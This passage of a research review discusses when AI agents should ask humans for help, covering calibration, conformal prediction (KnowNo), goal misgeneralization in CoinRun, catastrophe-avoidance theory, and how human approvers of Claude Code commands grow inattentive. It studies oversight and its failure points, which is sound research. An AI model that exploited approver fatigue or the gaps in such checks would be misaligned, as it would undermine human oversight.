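DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to teach the rule. They told the models that an error was four times as bad as a request for help, which makes 75% the right cutoff. For Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the share of correct decisions about when to ask only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Also letting the model reason at length raised the share to 78.8%. Fine-tuning it on worked examples of this calculation raised the share to almost 100%, even on a film-recommendation task absent from the training examples.

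This last result depended partly on the hint, which gave the model the accuracy it needed for the calculation. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%, and the model made up accuracy figures. It had learned to apply the cost rule but not to estimate p, and a change of domain makes that estimate harder.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. An agent can hand a task to a stronger model partway through its reasoning, and does so when it expects continuing to cost more than handing over. Shaikh derives a limit on the avoidable cost that depends on how well calibrated the agent's estimate of success is. Errors are hardest to prevent when the agent is confident about them.

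Engineers can also calibrate a trigger from outside the model. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method. Its system, KnowNo, has a language model propose four next steps for a robot, adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and has the model score all five. Beforehand, the engineers label the right option in about 400 example scenarios and find a cutoff that the right option's score usually reaches. For the robot to succeed 85% of the time, the right option must reach the cutoff in slightly more than 85% of the examples.

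In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose score reaches the cutoff. It acts if only one remains and otherwise asks a person to choose. Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter. If the plastic bowl scores 0.5, the metal bowl scores 0.3 and the cutoff is 0.2, the robot keeps both options and asks which bowl the user means.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food in several steps, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of the trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. On a set of kitchen tasks, Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with one that was worse at multiple-choice questions, and the method adapted by asking for help more often. The share of tasks that needed help rose from 67% to 86%, while the share planned correctly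 stayed at 87%.

KnowNo also illustrates that actions differ from labels in that more than one may be acceptable. If someone asks for a soda, either a Coke or a Sprite will do. Ren and colleagues extended their guarantee to such cases by requiring only that one acceptable option reach the cutoff. But if both drinks reach it, the robot still asks, although either would be acceptable. For an agent, p should be the probability that the chosen action is unacceptable, which can be close to zero even when the agent is unsure which of two actions to choose.

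The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same source as the labeled examples. If the robot moves to a different kind of kitchen, the old cutoff may be too low or too high, and the error may not be detectable from the scores alone.

### Agents that are confident and wrong

An agent can be confident in a new domain because it never learned to notice what has changed. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to go right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and kept going right. They then let the agent ask for moves from a second agent, trained with the coin in varying places, and compared different triggers for asking on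 1,000 levels.

Five triggers, including MSP, were based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action. All five did better than no help, but the agent mostly asked for help after it had passed the coin and reached the wall at the far right, and rarely when it reached the coin.

Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point and flags inputs that land far away. It worked better than the confidence triggers, especially when it used the agent's internal features. But it did only about as well as asking for help at random times, which also clearly beat all five confidence triggers. Random requests probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

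The researchers trained two triggers on the test levels to find out what a good trigger would look like, though a real agent could not be trained this way. With the first trigger, which used the screen image, the agent asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the second, which used only the agent's internal features, the agent asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%), because the trigger had been trained into a rule of asking near ledges, where many of the coins were. The agent's features apparently contained no information about the coin, so a trigger that relied on them could not respond to its new position.

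This is good evidence that an agent's own uncertainty is not enough to decide when it should ask for help. It is weaker evidence that the agent should ask about everything unfamiliar, because using the novelty detector worked no better than asking at random times.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, called YRC-Bench, of 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks. The agent first mastered a set of training tasks alone, then faced different tasks in which an expert could take control at any step. The researchers varied the penalty for getting help from zero to a level at which handing over a whole task would earn about zero reward.

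No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, though several were similar confidence scores that may have split first places between them. Asking for help at random was again among the stronger methods. Triggers based on the agent's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. Deep SVDD, from 2018, was the only novelty detector tested, and a newer one might have done better.

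A trigger trained with access to the test conditions did much better than the best practical method in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that comparing one score with one threshold is too simple a way to decide when to ask for help. In 15 environments, triggers that learned from the test tasks worked better when their input included the agent's surroundings as well as its internal features or action probabilities. A trigger may therefore need information that the agent does not use.

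### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A small risk at each step can become a large one over a long task. If every action has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of avoiding one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They want the agent's overall chance to approach the mentor's, while the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help falls towards zero.

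There is provably no general way for an agent to avoid catastrophe while rarely asking for help. For example, a line can be divided into many short sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one, so that the agent cannot infer the safe action in one section from the safe action in another. An agent that rarely asks must guess in most sections, and over a long enough run its wrong guesses make catastrophe almost certain. The agent can succeed only if the mentor's behavior follows some learnable pattern.

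Their algorithm for learnable cases stores some of the inputs it has asked about, together with the mentor's actions. For a new input x, a learning procedure proposes an action. The agent then looks at the stored inputs x′ for which the mentor chose that same action and asks if:

min ‖x − x′‖ > ε^(1/n)

Here n is the number of dimensions of the input, and ε is a small number the designer sets based on the length of the task. The agent also asks for help on a small, random share of steps, which helps the learning procedure find the right pattern.

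The distance test relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. A short distance therefore limits the harm of a wrong action, while the learning procedure limits how often wrong actions happen. In the cost rule, distance controls L more than p.

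This trigger resembles the rule of rejecting every shifted input, but it also depends on the action the agent proposes, so a familiar scene can prompt a request if the mentor has never chosen that action in a similar scene. The agent also stops asking about a new style as the mentor's answers accumulate. The first sketches of dogs might each prompt a request, but later ones would be close to sketches already stored.

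How far a sketch is from a photograph depends on how the agent represents them. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that an OOD score could replace the distance. In practice, this would bring back the problem that many such scores lead to the rejection of correctly classified sketches.

The guarantee also takes effect slowly when inputs have many dimensions. Its worst-case limit on requests for help grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of input dimensions. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is about 100,000 requests for one-dimensional inputs and 720,000 for ten-dimensional inputs. An image has many thousands of pixels, so the guarantee would be of little use for images without a much more compact representation. The actual number of requests could be lower than the limit.

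*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect what happens next. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows a separate path. An agent that crashes a car on the first day therefore does not count as successful just because it then does the best anyone could with a wrecked car. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both approach zero.

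Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, base the trigger on how much the agent stands to gain from asking. Their agent considers many models of how the world might work and updates the probability of each as it observes more. It keeps the most probable models until together they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and it chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. Call the value of that worst result Y. The agent also picks one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and computes the value X of letting that mentor act. It asks if:

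X > Y + Z

Z is random positive noise. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, X is 0.9 and Y is 0.6, the agent has a 15% chance of asking. If Y rises to 0.85, the chance falls to 2.5%. The agent also asks whenever Y is zero.

This agent becomes more likely to ask for help when some plausible model predicts a disaster, because that prediction lowers Y. If a robot enters a room with green walls instead of white ones, and every plausible model predicts that its plan will still work, the color does not affect Y, so the unfamiliar look alone does not make the robot ask. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero. They also prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes certain kinds of event that have not happened before. The proof assumes that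 the true world is among the agent's models, and the calculation is intractable in general, so real systems would need approximations.

### Mentors who err or stop checking

The break-even figures assumed a perfect mentor. If the mentor has a probability m of being wrong, asking pays only when:

(p − m) × L > 1

Suppose the mentor gets 10% of the shifted inputs wrong. Asking about all 300 gives a total loss of 300 + 30L, while asking only when the score flags an input gives 96 + 45.6L. Asking about everything has the lowest total loss only when L is above about 13, compared with 5.67 for a perfect mentor. If the mentor is wrong as often as the agent, no request is worth making.

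Mentors may well be less reliable on shifted inputs. A doctor who is used to one scanner could misread images from another, and some of Baek and colleagues' overexposed photographs were easier for the network than they would be for a person. The formal guarantees don't remove this problem. Plaut and colleagues' agents can learn from an imperfect mentor, but they are only guaranteed to do nearly as well as that mentor. Ren and colleagues assume that the person answers faithfully.

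Frequent requests can also make mentors less careful. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve each command before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. That could mean that most commands were safe, so the company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

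Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, so they may have cared less about the files than they would about their own. Approving a command is also easier to do without thinking than naming the animal in a photograph. In Claude Code itself, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval but only 3% of the requests to run a command.

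Even so, inattention on this scale would change the calculation. If a mentor stops a share c of errors, asking is worthwhile when c × p × L is above 1. For shifted inputs with a 30% error rate, L must exceed 3.3 if the mentor stops every error, about 20 if the mentor stops 17%, and about 67 if the mentor stops 5%. An agent that asks about every shifted input may therefore make each request less useful.

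Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often, but also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. This suggests that people may respond better to occasional signs of trouble than to frequent requests.

How an agent asks for help also matters. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who only watches for danger may fail to recognize a harmful sequence of actions, even one the mentor would never have carried out. An agent can reduce this risk by asking what the mentor would do, rather than asking the mentor to approve the agent's plan.

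### An alarm for a change of domain

A change of domain usually lasts for many steps. If it starts to snow, a delivery robot will see snow in the next thousand frames, and a trigger that is applied to each frame separately could send a thousand requests for the same reason. The errors may also share one cause, as they did in CoinRun. Both are reasons to add a slower signal, computed over many inputs together, that alerts the mentor once.

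Guérin and colleagues describe a definition that suits such an alarm. A set of inputs counts as out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user chooses. This definition depends on the model and applies only to sets, so an alarm based on it could detect a drop in performance over time but not individual errors.

Without labels, the alarm has to estimate whether a shift is harmful. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives two examples in which appearance is a poor guide to harm. Blacking out the corners of handwritten digits changed how the pictures looked, but a small network still classified nearly all of them correctly. Heart patients' records from two new sources looked similar to the training data when plotted, but a network's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.42, where guessing gives about 0.5.

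Ginsberg's thesis develops Detectron, the batch test described earlier, which trains extra classifiers to disagree with the deployed one on new inputs. Ginsberg set the alarm threshold by running the test 100 times on sets of 50 ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10 and choosing a level of disagreement that only 5% of the runs exceeded. The alarm went off 83% of the time on sets of 50 pictures from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection with the same ten classes.

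An alarm like this comes too late to prevent the first errors. The test needs 50 inputs, so if 30% of the agent's answers in a new domain are wrong, the agent will make about 15 errors before the test can run. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an agent that runs the test after every 50 inputs can also expect one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary inputs.

The two signals work better together. In the simplest design, the agent asks about a decision when its estimate of p × L for that decision is above 1. When the alarm goes off, the mentor checks the next 50 inputs, and the agent uses the error rate among them to decide how often to ask in the new domain.

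Suppose L is 10 and a change of domain lasts for 300 inputs. The agent might get 30% of them wrong, as in the stream, or only 2%. In both cases, assume that the score flags 60% of the inputs the agent gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right, and that the alarm always goes off after the first 50 inputs. The mentor is again perfect.

| Trigger | Cost if 30% are wrong | Cost if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
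| Never ask | 900 | 60 |
| Ask when the score flags an input | 456 | 86 |
| Ask about every shifted input | 300 | 300 |
| Score and alarm | 326 | 104 |

With both signals, the agent relies on the score for the first 50 inputs and the mentor checks the next 50. If the agent gets about 15 of those wrong, it asks about the remaining 200 as well. If it gets only one wrong, it stops asking. Using both signals never has the lowest cost in the table, but it comes fairly close in both domains, and the agent does not have to know beforehand which one it is in. If the two domains are equally likely, the average cost is 215, compared with 271 for the score alone and 300 for asking about everything. The advantage would be smaller with a real alarm, which sometimes fails to go off.

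Claude Code already has a simple version of this arrangement. Its automatic check judges each action separately, but if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. Because this rule counts blocked actions rather than detecting a new domain, it would miss a change of domain that didn't lead the check to block actions as dangerous.

It would also help the mentor to know what has changed. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers might want to clean up one kind of input, discard another and retrain the model on a third. They can't always identify the kind from a single score. If sketches of dogs and photographs of bicycles get the same range of scores, someone who sees only the scores can't tell 100 sketches from 100 bicycles. Jaziri and colleagues prove that,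 under a mild condition, any single score leaves some different kinds of shift indistinguishable. The proof doesn't show that sketches and new classes are among those kinds. But in their experiments on CIFAR-10, the scores for different kinds of shift overlapped heavily, even though the detectors were good at telling shifted pictures from ordinary ones.

DISC uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. It takes measurements at several noise levels and uses them together to identify the kind of shift. It matched or beat existing detectors at spotting unusual inputs, and could also tell different kinds of shift apart. That could help a mentor choose between adding a class and collecting more pictures of an old one. DISC would not measure how often the agent is wrong in the new domain, so the mentor would still need to check a sample.

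### When the other definitions give the right trigger

People who would reject every shifted input can point out that when errors are grave, the mentor must check many inputs before the agent can stop asking. If L is 10, the agent should stop asking once its error rate is below 10%, and at most one error in 50 checks is fairly good evidence that the rate is that low. If L is 100, the error rate must be below 1%, and the mentor would need to check 299 inputs without finding an error to establish this with 95% confidence. In a domain that lasts for 300 inputs, the agent would then ask about nearly every one. In that case, the lack of testing under these conditions is a good reason to reject every shifted input, at least until someone has tested the system.

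At the other extreme, an agent that generalizes well should follow full-spectrum detection. If it gets only 2% of shifted inputs wrong, asking about all of them isn't worthwhile until L reaches 50. But it is certain to get new-class inputs wrong, so asking about those is worthwhile whenever L is above 1. For an agent, the equivalent of a new-class input is a situation where none of the actions it is considering is right. KnowNo covers this case with "option not listed here", and if that is the right option, the person supplies the missing action. A separate detector for new classes can therefore be worth having even when preventing errors is the only goal.

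Considering how much harm errors do also changes how we should view Anthony and colleagues' objection to answers that are right by luck. Suppose one in ten ink-covered lesions is malignant, as in the earlier example. If missing a cancer is more than ten times as bad as asking for help, the agent should ask about every such lesion. But a doctor who sees only the same photograph can't see through the ink either, so the agent should ask for a new photograph instead of a second opinion.
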